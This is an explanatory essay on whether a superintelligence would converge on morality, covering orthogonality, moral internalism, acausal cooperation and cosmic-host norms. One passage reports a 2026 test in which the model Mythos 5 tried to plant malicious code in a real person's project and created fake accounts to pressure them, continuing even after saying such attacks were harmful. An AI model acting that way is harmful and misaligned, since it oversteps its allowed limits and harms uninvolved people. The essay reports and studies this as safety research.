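# Cosmic norms and the claim that superintelligence converges on morality

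## Orthogonality, moral realism and cooperation without contact

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Philosophers and AI researchers have long disagreed about whether such a system would behave morally if nobody had managed to make it care about morality. An old argument that it would is that such an intelligent mind would work out what is right and do it. A newer argument is that there may be norms that hold across the whole cosmos, among civilizations and machines that never meet, and that a superintelligence might follow them because doing so serves whatever goals it already has.

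Suppose a superintelligence has only one final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake, and that goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It will also want steel, factories and electricity, but only as instrumental goals, meaning as ways to make paperclips. Left to itself, it might turn all the matter it could reach, including people, into paperclips. It might still behave well if it came to see that paperclips are not worth pursuing, or if it found that good conduct yields more of them.

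These hopes depend on different assumptions. The moral convergence claim holds that sufficiently intelligent agents come to know moral truth and act on it, whatever goals they began with. A machine built to make paperclips would therefore drop that goal once it recognized that the goal wasn't worth pursuing. In the incentive argument, the machine keeps its goal and changes only its conduct, because behaving well helps it make paperclips.

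### Intelligence and final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard reason for doubting that intelligence brings good goals, which he named the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes" on which possible agents can differ independently. An agent at any level of intelligence could therefore, in principle, have almost any final goal.

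Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at reaching goals, which includes prediction, planning, and reasoning from ends to means. It does not include good judgment about which ends to have. He illustrates the difference with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, and the orthogonality thesis concerns only planning skill. Someone who defines intelligence to include wisdom about ends can reject the thesis, but they would be rejecting a different claim, and that would leave open what a machine with the planning skill but not the wisdom might do.

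Armstrong points out in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is false if read strictly. An agent that wants above all to be less efficient will not stay highly intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down cannot function at all. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals of crippling complexity, and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any other goal.

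The case for this is easiest to see with one classical design for a rational agent, which keeps the utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) separate from the machinery that searches for high-scoring plans. Engineers could replace the utility function without changing the search. But many systems, including neural networks and humans, have no such separable part, so Armstrong also considers what would follow if no efficient agent could have some goal G. A human society with a million years, huge resources and every motive to build such an agent would have to fail. That might be true for some exotic goal, but it is very hard to see what would stop them if the goal were making paperclips.

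### Possible, likely, harmful

Discussions of the orthogonality thesis often conflate three claims: that a superintelligence could have bad goals, that the ones people build are likely to have them, and that a superintelligence with bad goals would do harm. Only the first is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom says explicitly that it concerns what is logically possible, and Armstrong thinks it is useful to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

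How likely bad goals are depends on how people build these systems, and we can learn very little about that from an argument about the space of all possible minds. Designers aim for a small region of that space rather than picking goals at random, though they may miss. Bostrom suspects that a machine that values only the decimals of pi would be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare.

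Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* offers more direct evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a numerical reward. Designers can choose almost any reward and still train a system that becomes excellent at collecting it. Some game-playing systems have found exploits that let them collect reward indefinitely by moving in circles, without playing the game as its makers intended. So a system can be competent without having sensible aims, at least in narrow tasks. Dung leaves open whether this would happen as easily in a system that can handle a wide range of real-world problems. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that it might not, because learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may be closely connected to learning to respond to its other features. If Railton is right, a superintelligence with bad goals is still possible,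 as the orthogonality thesis holds, but there is much less reason to expect one.

The claim about harm also depends on what Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis, that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal. An agent that wants paperclips next year has reason to still exist and still want paperclips then. It also has reason to become smarter, improve its technology and gather resources. A modest goal does not guarantee safety, because an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using spare resources to recheck that it had made 32. People consist of usable matter and might also interfere, so a machine can have reason to remove them without any ill will.

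But this reasoning depends on circumstances. Bostrom grants that one might arrange matters so that promoting human welfare is the machine's best route to its goal. If destroying humanity would ever yield more paperclips, however, its conduct "would instantly take a sinister turn". He adds the qualification that if a superintelligence cannot rule out the existence of other powerful superintelligences, strategic considerations complicate its instrumental reasons in ways nobody yet fully understands.

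The incentive argument starts from that complication. Its defenders can accept that a superintelligence might have bad goals, or even probably would, and still deny that it would act on them in the way Bostrom feared. Defenders of the moral convergence claim have to argue that bad goals are impossible or unlikely.

### Moral realism

The paperclip machine can discover that its goal is not worth pursuing only if there is a fact of that kind. Moral realists hold that there are such facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), realists agree that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of these claims are true. Some accounts add that moral facts are independent of human thought and practice. The moral convergence claim needs this addition, so moral realism here means the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone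 thinks of them. If morality consisted entirely in human attitudes, a machine that studied it would learn about humans, and it is unclear why that should bear on what the machine ought to do.

In the 2020 survey of professional philosophers, reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62% accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26% accepted or leaned toward anti-realism. But even if a moral truth exists, a superintelligence might not find it, or might find it and not act on it. Bostrom therefore treats the orthogonality thesis as compatible with objective moral facts. Those who expect moral convergence must explain why knowing a moral truth would lead a superintelligence to act on it.

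### Cooperating with a near-copy

The incentive argument doesn't need moral facts, only a reason for the paperclip machine to be considerate toward others. One ordinary reason might be the chance of someday meeting someone stronger. A more unusual possibility is acausal cooperation, in which agents who cannot affect each other cooperate because they reason about or resemble each other. The prisoner's dilemma shows how this is supposed to work.

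Two players, out of contact, each choose to cooperate or to defect. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting gets you 5 instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting gets you 1 instead of 0. So defecting is better whatever the other player does, but two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

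Nothing here requires the players to be selfish in the everyday sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes, players who rationally pursue any goals at all can end up in the same hole. Imagine that the paperclip machine's counterpart, in a galaxy it will never reach, wants staples, and that each could spend some of its resources on what the other wants. The payoffs then measure success at paperclips for one and at staples for the other. (Two machines that both wanted paperclips, and did not mind where, would have no conflict to resolve.)

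Now suppose that, staples aside, the counterpart is a near-copy that makes decisions so much like you do that the two of you usually choose alike. Let p be the probability that its choice matches yours, whichever choice you make. If you cooperate, you get 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so cooperating is worth 3p. If you defect, you get 1 with probability p and 5 otherwise, so defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is worth more when 3p exceeds 5 − 4p, which happens when p exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. At p = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4, so you should cooperate. At p = 0.5, where the other's choice matches yours no more often than a coin toss would, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 3, so you should defect.

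That calculation follows evidential decision theory, in which an agent weighs each outcome by its probability *given* that the agent performs the act. Your cooperating is evidence that your near-copy cooperates too, and under this theory that raises the expected value of cooperating.

In causal decision theory, only an act's effects count. Your choice has no effect on a machine in another galaxy, so the machine cooperates with the same probability q whatever you do. Cooperating is then worth 3q, and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is always positive, so an agent who follows causal decision theory defects whether the other machine is a stranger, a near-copy or a perfect copy.

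The 5/7 threshold is specific to these payoffs. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, works through a version in which each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and receives a million if and only if the other prisoner declines to take theirs. In that version, the two theories disagree once the average estimated chance of a match exceeds 0.5005 (assuming that value is proportional to money), so even a very poor replica is enough. How alike two agents must be before evidential theory favors cooperating depends heavily on how much each stands to gain from the other's help, compared with what it gives up by helping.

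Lewis mainly argued that this dilemma is the same puzzle as Newcomb's problem, which already divided decision theorists. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or the closed box and a visible thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Taking only the closed box corresponds to cooperating, and taking both to defecting. Lewis would take the thousand dollars no matter how reliable the predictor was, and would defect no matter how similar the prisoners were.

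Philosophers have not settled the matter. The chief argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the replies of causal theory's defenders. They answer that the case rewards irrationality, because taking only the closed box is evidence that the million is there but does not put it there. They can concede that, before the prediction, it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the predictor may respond to it. But a distant counterpart that never observes the paperclip machine cannot respond to its dispositions, so on causal theory the machine gains nothing by cultivating them.

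Among philosophers who answered the question in the 2020 survey, 31% favored one box, 39% favored two, and the rest gave some other answer. Specialists leaned much further toward two boxes, the causal verdict. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, which breaks down the same survey, reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists chose two boxes and 21% chose one. Most of these specialists therefore reject the reasoning that acausal cooperation needs, but these are the opinions of a small group, and the incentive argument depends on how a superintelligence would decide.

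Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have proposed functional decision theory as an alternative to both theories. Someone following it asks what would happen if the theory recommended a given choice to everyone who follows it, so two followers who face each other would cooperate. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), rejects the proposal and thinks the causal verdict is correct even against an exact twin. He says cooperation could instead come from building agents who care what happens to others. With the payoffs above, a player who valued both players' payoffs equally would compare totals. Cooperating would give a total of 6 rather than 5 if the other player cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the other defects, so causal theory would recommend it.

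The paperclip machine does not care about staples, so it cannot take that route unless its goals change. Bostrom noted in 2012 that evidential decision theory might give an agent a reason to change its goals. If it adopted a final goal that was altruistic toward distant agents like itself, this would be evidence that they had done the same for it. But Bostrom added that the agent could get an equivalent result by keeping its old goals and choosing at each moment as if it had the new ones.

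## The claim that a superintelligence would discover morality and obey it

If there are moral facts, the paperclip machine still has to find out what they are, and finding out has to change what it does. As Dung reports, the mathematician Olle Häggström put these steps together in 2018 in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks of them.
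2. It is possible to know them.
3. A superintelligence would know them.
4. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
5. So a superintelligence would have some motivation to act morally, and would act on it.

The first premise is moral realism, and the second denies moral skepticism, the view that nobody can have moral knowledge. The third relies on the definition of superintelligence, since ethics is one of the domains in which such a system should outperform humans. The fourth is moral internalism. Without it, the machine could know everything about ethics and still pursue an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips.

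Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out what the hope would require, calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and doubts that the requirements hold. One requirement is an internalism that compels a sufficiently intelligent agent to act on the morality it knows. Philosophers usually mean something weaker by internalism. The definition in *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) requires only "at least a minimal motivation", which other motivations can outweigh. Someone can judge that they ought to give up their seat on the bus, feel a slight pull to do so, and stay seated. Similarly, a machine with a slight pull toward sparing humanity and a much stronger one toward making paperclips would make paperclips. The numbered argument therefore needs a further premise, that moral motivation would be strong enough to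 outweigh the machine's other motivations.

Strong internalism says that the link between judgment and motivation holds for everyone, while conditional internalism says that it holds only for people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. The conditional form allows for someone with severe depression who judges that they ought to help a friend but feels no inclination to do it. However, it helps the convergence argument much less, because nobody has reason to assume that a machine would be psychologically normal by human standards. If the condition is practical rationality, we would first have to know whether being rational includes having sensible ends.

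The argument needs both moral realism and internalism. Dung takes figures from the 2020 PhilPapers survey for metaethicists, who study what morality is. Of these, 65.35% accepted or leaned toward moral realism, while 41.18% favored internalism and 44.80% favored externalism, which denies the necessary link. If the two views were independent, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both (0.6535 × 0.4118). Dung cautions that the true share is probably lower, because realists are more likely to be externalists and the views are therefore probably not independent.

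Realism and internalism are hard to combine if David Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire. On his view, a moral judgment that always motivates must be partly a desire, and it is hard to see how a machine could acquire such a judgment just by discovering a fact. If the judgment is only a belief about a fact, the machine could hold it and not care. A realist who is also an internalist therefore has to say that Hume was wrong and that some beliefs motivate by themselves. That position is respectable, but it is a further commitment, and Bostrom has said that the orthogonality thesis does not depend on Hume being right.

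### Knowing without caring

Dung grants strong internalism for the sake of argument and still thinks the conclusion does not follow. The standard objection to internalism is the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well, perhaps well enough to teach it, and feels no motivation to follow it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists usually accept that such people exist but deny that they sincerely make moral judgments. On this view, an amoralist who says "I ought to keep my promise" may mean only that other people would call it an obligation, or may not fully grasp the concept.

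Strong internalism does not rule out a superintelligence that says killing is wrong, explains why better than any philosopher could, and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine was not making a genuine moral judgment when it said killing is wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

The argument equivocates between two senses of moral knowledge. In the first sense, knowing what is right means being able to give correct answers to moral questions and follow the reasoning behind them. A superintelligence would very likely have that ability, but amoralists have it too, without being motivated by it. In the second, knowing what is right means making a moral judgment that includes some motivation to act on it, and high intelligence doesn't guarantee that a machine would have this kind of knowledge.

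A defender could reply that an amoralist who does not fully grasp moral concepts has a cognitive gap that a superintelligence would not have. But even with that gap, the amoralist can predict what decent people will say, catch a bad argument and write good papers on ethics. If the deficit appears only in what the amoralist wants, a machine could have the same deficit and still excel on every test of understanding.

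Newer versions of the argument have the same problem. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective values whatever its designers want. If a "genuine moral agent" means one that acts on moral reasons, this claim is nearly true by definition, and it leaves open whether a superintelligence would be such an agent.

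Current AI models can answer moral questions correctly and still act against their answers. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, the model tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), this caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation. They took the model's summary of its earlier work, added evidence that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise, and then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. After about four additions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Even after sixteen, it continued the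 attack in every run where it was allowed to continue. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people.

Mythos 5 may never have judged that its attacks were wrong while it was carrying them out, so this evidence does not show that it is an amoralist. In its written reasoning, it often asserted on poor grounds that the target was simulated, and often did not mention harm at all. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training in good behavior may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the training details needed to check this. Because Mythos 5 is not a superintelligence, the case illustrates a gap that the convergence argument has to close but does not show whether greater intelligence would close it.

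### Could a superintelligence question its goal?

Another argument for moral convergence starts from the ability to reflect and does not depend on internalism. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) distinguish instrumental intelligence from general intelligence. Instrumental intelligence finds means to a given goal, while general intelligence, the kind humans have, includes asking whether the goal is worth having. They accept that instrumental intelligence can go with any goal. But they think that only a general intelligence could escape human control, and that the usual argument for danger from superintelligence therefore relies on two different notions of intelligence.

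Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved program for playing Go. A program that considers only moves on the board threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it has to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a program that can think that far beyond the board could not also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a small child can see that the point is not to crush the child, and may lose on purpose. Müller and Cannon say that any line between the thoughts such a program could have and the ones it could not "seems to be arbitrary".

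They conclude that the standard argument for existential risk is unsound, which is a weaker claim than that a superintelligence would be good. Their point leads to moral convergence only if we also assume that a machine that questioned its goals would change them for the better.

Dung replies that the machine might be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it. If you want your football team to win, you have a reason not to become someone who wants the other team to win, because you might then switch sides. The paperclip machine has the same kind of reason to keep its goal of making paperclips.

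Häggström gives a fuller version of this reply. Suppose something prompts the machine to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips. To compare the two goals it needs a standard, and while it is deciding, its standard is still the number of paperclips. By that standard it should nearly always keep its goal. Similarly, the Go program can consider every thought on Müller and Cannon's list without accepting it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone does not have negative utility when the number of wins stays the same, and a very intelligent Go program would see this.

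Häggström considers the realist objection that "better" and "negative utility" need not be defined by the machine's own goal. Even if killing everyone is objectively bad, for instance because it lowers the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, the Go program can learn this and keep pursuing its goal in Go. The discovery would change its conduct only if moral facts motivated whoever knows them, so the objection again depends on internalism.

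The reply holds up so far, but it has a weak point. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine that intelligent could not rise above its narrow goal of making paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximize paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. He has since conceded that this answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal like maximizing paperclips, and the convergence claim disputes that a superintelligence could have one.

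Häggström, crediting a suggestion by Armstrong, describes a machine's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere according to the orthogonality thesis, but always ends at the one true morality according to the convergence claim. There may also be possibilities in between. For example, the path might end at one of several points, depending on where it began. Designers would then have some influence over the outcome, but less than the orthogonality thesis suggests.

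People are the best evidence that reflection can change a final goal. Someone raised to care only about money may come to think that friendship matters more. Dung offers two explanations of why machines might differ. The first counts only basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, as human final goals, since people do not reason themselves out of these. This seems too restrictive, because it would make friendship, justice and nearly everything else people care about into means of satisfying a few bodily needs. The second, better explanation is that in many current AI systems, a training process unrelated to the system's own reasoning appears to set its final goal, which may not be true of humans. This explains why machines might differ from people, but does not show that they do.

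Dung and Häggström both allow that a machine would sometimes have a reason to give up its goal. Häggström imagines that a far more powerful AI captures the paperclip machine and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the machine refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal. Its old goal gave it the reason to change, and it has learned nothing about morality.

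### Might morality come with general learning?

The replies above defend the claim that a superintelligence could have bad goals. Some critics care more about whether anyone is likely to build one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Classical decision theory represents an agent's beliefs and preferences as independent variables, and it is fair to doubt that real minds divide so neatly. But the orthogonality thesis is only that the separation is possible. Showing that the separation is unlikely requires evidence that intelligence and good values develop together.

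Dung discusses historical evidence from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, and Werner Heisenberg was a rare exception. If intelligence helped the others see what was wrong with Nazism, a much greater intelligence might see such things more clearly still. But the regime drove many of these scientists out because they were Jewish, so their opposition is weak evidence about the effect of intelligence alone. Most people also already care about others to some degree, so learning that a policy causes terrible suffering can change how they act, whereas the paperclip machine would only use that fact in its plans.

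In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) suggests that moral learning is tied to general learning. He argues that if the two share a "root connection", engineers could not simply leave morality out of a generally intelligent system, because removing it would seriously damage the system's other abilities.

Part of the case comes from child development. Infants receive little explicit teaching in their first years, but they watch people closely and learn to predict their behavior. By nine months they can infer a person's goal from what that person does. Later they learn that other people may have desires and beliefs different from their own. At three or four, children question adults' rules that they think are harmful or unfair. Railton compares this with language. AI systems have learned grammar from large amounts of text without anyone programming in the rules, and they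 might learn the moral structure of human life in a similar way.

Railton also cites research on people whose moral responses are impaired. Psychopaths tend to have serious problems with attention and impulse control, despite their reputation for being cold and clever, and they are poor at anticipating bad outcomes, including for themselves. Manipulative people may do well individually by exploiting communities that others sustain, but no known human community consists mainly of such people. Because human general intelligence depends heavily on sharing knowledge, Railton thinks the ability to sustain cooperation may be part of general intelligence. For example, self-driving cars that share their data will learn to drive safely much faster than cars that each use their data for their own advantage.

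This evidence supports the claim that a general intelligence would understand other people's goals, but it is less clear whether it would care about them. In Railton's own account, an artificial system capable of empathy has to model what others want and also give their goals weight for their own sake when it decides what to do. A good con artist can model what others want without giving their goals that weight. The findings on psychopaths bear on caring, but the human brain may be built so that the same abnormality affects both conscience and self-control, and a machine need not share that design. The cars can pool their data because they all have the same goal, and a thousand copies of the paperclip machine could likewise share everything they learned while still giving no weight to anyone else.

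Still, Railton's hypothesis has the advantage of being testable. If it is right, training a capable system to ignore ethical considerations should make it noticeably worse at tasks unrelated to ethics. Dung's game-playing systems do not settle the question, because their tasks were narrow.

The philosopher Steve Petersen argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) that good values could come from working out what a goal means. He observes that even "maximize paperclips" is vague. It leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometers long, or clips that could never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper and all the people. Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out its own final goal.

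To learn that one final goal is better than another, an agent needs a standard to judge them by, and that standard then seems to have been its real final goal all along. To avoid this problem, Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. The machine would adjust its beliefs and tentative goals until they fit together, which would give it some guidance without giving it another goal. People seem to do something like this when they work out what they really want from life.

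Petersen then argues that coherence would lead the machine to consider others. Software can copy itself, split, and swap memories, so a machine would find no sharp line between its own future self and a descendant that carries on its project. It would want its successors to respect its goals. By the same reasoning, it would see itself as the successor of the humans who built it and would work out its own goal from what they wanted, which was paperclips that people could use. The designers' goals are connected to other people's, so the machine would look for a coherent way to take everyone's goals into account. Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

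The step from successors to designers is the most doubtful. We know that natural selection gave us many of our desires because they led our ancestors to have more children, but few people conclude that they ought to have as many children as possible. An agent can know exactly where its goals came from without adopting the goals of whatever produced it, or anything like them. Coherence also doesn't obviously favor useful paperclips, since a machine that decided to count the 20-nanometer ones would have a clear and consistent goal too.

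Petersen presents this case as a devil's advocate and puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. An argument can have that chance of being right even if each step is plausible. If six independent steps each had an 82% chance of being right, all six would be right about 30% of the time. Petersen makes an exception for simple goals. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and range of sizes, the machine would have nothing to work out, and "we would still be in serious trouble".

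### Does being rational include responding to reasons?

Most of these replies assume that a machine can judge a change of goal only by the goal it already has. A realist can reply that this misunderstands rationality. Parfit imagines a man who does not care about agony on future Tuesdays. The man knows how much it will hurt, and he may be excellent at planning. If he is still irrational, then rationality must involve more than planning well for whatever one happens to want. It must include responding to reasons that do not come from one's desires, such as the reason to avoid agony on any day of the week. On this view, a fully rational machine would see that there is no good reason to kill people for paperclips, even if it had no prior desire to be moral.

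The realist can add that intelligence already involves responding to reasons for belief. A machine can update its beliefs on evidence without a separate desire to believe the truth, and reasons for action may work the same way. A machine able to take over the world would also know a great deal of mathematics, even though it can't observe mathematical truths. If it can discover those, perhaps it can discover moral truths as well.

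This is the best answer defenders of moral convergence have, and it challenges the view that intelligence is nothing but skill at reaching goals. But ignoring evidence affects the paperclip machine very differently from ignoring moral reasons. If the machine ignores evidence about metals, its factories fail and it makes fewer paperclips, so both the machine and its designers have a reason to correct the fault. Ignoring the wrongness of killing may not reduce its output at all.

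The comparison with mathematics has a similar problem. Mathematical mistakes tend to show up as contradictions or in bridges that fall down, but a terrible moral outlook can be consistent. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering. If reasoning mainly makes an agent's views more coherent, an agent that starts with terrible views may reason very well and never reach the truth. That would undermine the premise that a superintelligence would know what is right, regardless of whether it would care.

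Even the Tuesday example may help the realist less than it seems to. Following the philosopher Sharon Street, Petersen imagines such a person booking a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she must plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her preferences may strike us as irrational because they set her against herself. The paperclip machine has no such conflict, because its goal is the same every day.

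If the realist is right about rationality, a fully rational superintelligence would act morally. But a superintelligence might not be fully rational in this richer sense. As Bostrom said of Parfit's man, an agent could plan superbly without being rational in this sense, and changing the definition of intelligence would not make such an agent any safer. To predict that real machines would act morally, someone would have to show that whatever makes a machine good at science and strategy also makes it sensitive to moral reasons. The concept of rationality alone can't show this, though Railton's hypothesis, if true, would help.

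Moral convergence would not necessarily be good for us either. Häggström recalls that Bostrom raised one troubling possibility in 2014. If the true morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace us with something better at it, because human brains are a very inefficient way to turn matter into pleasure. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which we would devote almost all of the accessible universe to pleasure and keep one galaxy, the Milky Way, for ourselves. But that would require designers who could choose the machine's values. If the convergence claim is true, they could not reserve the Milky Way for us unless morality happened to allow it.

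## What cosmic norms are and what reasons there are to follow them

The incentive argument works only if some norms hold across the whole cosmos and a superintelligence has some reason to follow them. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom, 2022) starts its explanation of what such norms could be with human groups. People learn to predict which of their actions will anger others and how those others' friends will react. Over time, a group reaches some agreement, often unspoken, about what to condemn and how to punish it. Powerful and prestigious members have more say in this.

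On this account, a group's moral norms are the patterns in what its members praise and blame, after a slight correction for mistakes. Suppose villagers condemn a woman for poisoning a well she never went near. Their anger depends on a simple factual error, so it doesn't reveal a norm against anything she did. Bostrom keeps the correction slight because people use norms to predict how others will treat them. The woman can clear up the mistake about the well, but she can't make the villagers reflect for a million years, so other changes of mind that would take that long don't help her.

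Communities are often part of larger ones. A professional association has its own rules, and its members also live in a country and belong to humanity. Bostrom conjectures that norms form the same kind of hierarchy, perhaps with cosmic norms at the top. Cosmic norms could matter even to someone who never deals with the top level. For example, suppose only a junior manager can reward or punish a worker, and a senior manager can reward or punish the junior manager. A worker who knows what the senior manager wants can better predict what the junior manager will do.

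The example depends on a chain of people who can affect one another. If a civilization is too far away to affect anyone near the paperclip machine, there is no such chain, and its norms have to matter for some other reason.

### The cosmic host

Cosmic norms would come from the cosmic host, meaning the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the scale of the whole cosmos, including any other universes. Its members might be civilizations that span galaxies, superintelligences, gods, or beings who run simulated worlds. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, thinks that a host probably exists, because there are several ways in which one could:

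- We may be living in a simulation. If so, at least one simulator exists.
- The universe may be infinite, or so large that it very probably contains many advanced civilizations. Astronomical observation gives this some support, although the part of the universe we can observe may well contain no civilization but ours.
- Many other universes may exist, as some theories of physics imply.
- There may be a god or gods.
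- Humans may create superintelligences that later become a cosmic host.

The case for other universes includes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Bostrom is unsure how much this adds, because the branches that contain advanced civilizations might have too little weight to count for much. But many-worlds could make it more likely that we live in a simulation. To put numbers on his example, suppose that a fair quantum coin toss decides whether a simulator exists, and that it would run 1,000 histories like ours. If only one outcome happens, we have about a 50% chance of being in a simulation. If both happen, in branches of equal weight, there are 1,000 simulated histories and two unsimulated ones, and the chance rises to 99.8%.

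Some philosophers also treat their own existence as evidence for theories that imply more observers. This principle, the self-indication assumption, favors a large cosmos with many observers, but other philosophers reject it.

A host could exist in several ways, which makes it more likely that there is one, but the possible hosts differ in what they could do to the paperclip machine. A simulator could switch it off, while a civilization in another universe presumably could not. If the only host is a superintelligence that humans build, it might be the paperclip machine itself, which would then have nobody else's norms to follow. So the incentive argument fails if it combines the high probability that some host exists with powers that only a simulator or a god would have.

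Bostrom grants that the host might not control every region. Some places may be too far away for any member to reach, and a simulator may have reasons not to interfere. He compares this restraint to that of parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but would not inject the child with a serum to guarantee it.

The host might still care what happens in such places, and it might have some influence there by acting within its own territory on things that matter to agents outside it. For example, a host might make paperclips in its own galaxies if it predicted that the distant paperclip machine would spare the inhabited planets it found. A machine that expected this would have a reason to spare them. But this would work only if the machine valued paperclips it would never see, the host could predict the machine's conduct well, and the machine took all this into account when deciding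 what to do.

### Shared preferences or coordination

A cosmos full of advanced civilizations might have no norms. Bostrom allows that the members of a cosmic host might fight or ignore each other, or might agree about everything. If the host is a single god, it might be unified by nature. A host with several members might be unified because they all develop the same preferences, or because they coordinate despite having different ones.

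Bostrom calls the development of shared preferences "ontogenetic convergence" and suggests three forms it could take. First, sufficiently enlightened individuals might all arrive at the same values. Second, advanced societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves might move toward the same norms whatever their histories. Human societies have not done so yet, but he thinks this is weak evidence against convergence because their circumstances are about to change greatly. Third, civilizations that fail to give their AI systems the values they intended might nearly all fail in the same direction.

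All three are explicit claims about convergence. The one about enlightened individuals is close to the moral convergence claim and faces many of the same objections, although the values everyone arrived at would not have to be the morally true ones. The one about failed designs shows that civilizations could converge on something far from morality. If nearly every civilization accidentally built a paperclip machine, the host's members would all want paperclips, and its norms would favor making them. None of this contradicts the orthogonality thesis, which allows some goals to be much more common than others. But Bostrom offers the three claims only as possibilities, and showing that any of them is likely would require evidence about how minds actually develop.

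Members of the cosmic host don't have to want the same things to coordinate. Those who meet could develop norms as human groups do, and those who never meet might predict one another's choices and take these predictions into account in their own. Bostrom had earlier mentioned other possible reasons to follow norms. A civilization might dislike the thought that others disapprove of the kind of thing it does, even if they will never learn of it. It might also be unsure whether it is inside another civilization's simulation.

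Even enemies can want the same rule. Two countries at war may both wish that a strong arbitrator would make them stop. A paperclip machine and a staple machine could both support a rule against destroying factories without either valuing what the other makes. Coordination therefore doesn't, on its face, require minds to come to share values, though the machines may need to reason in similar ways to coordinate.

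### Contact, influence and correlation

ukc10014, a doctoral student at Goldsmiths, University of London, who publishes under that name, examined the assumptions behind the cosmic host in *What can we say about the cosmic host?* (March 2026). Besides the existence of other advanced civilizations, the argument needs our idea of rationality to apply to them. At least some of them must be able to coordinate over vast distances, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos at large. Some of those preferences must then give others a moral or prudential reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to find out what they are. Each assumption depends on the ones before it.

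Advanced civilizations might stay small, hide from each other, or shut down most of their activity for billions of years, until a colder universe lets them compute more efficiently. There is very little evidence for any of these possibilities. A cosmos with only such civilizations would contain plenty of advanced minds, but few would try to influence the others.

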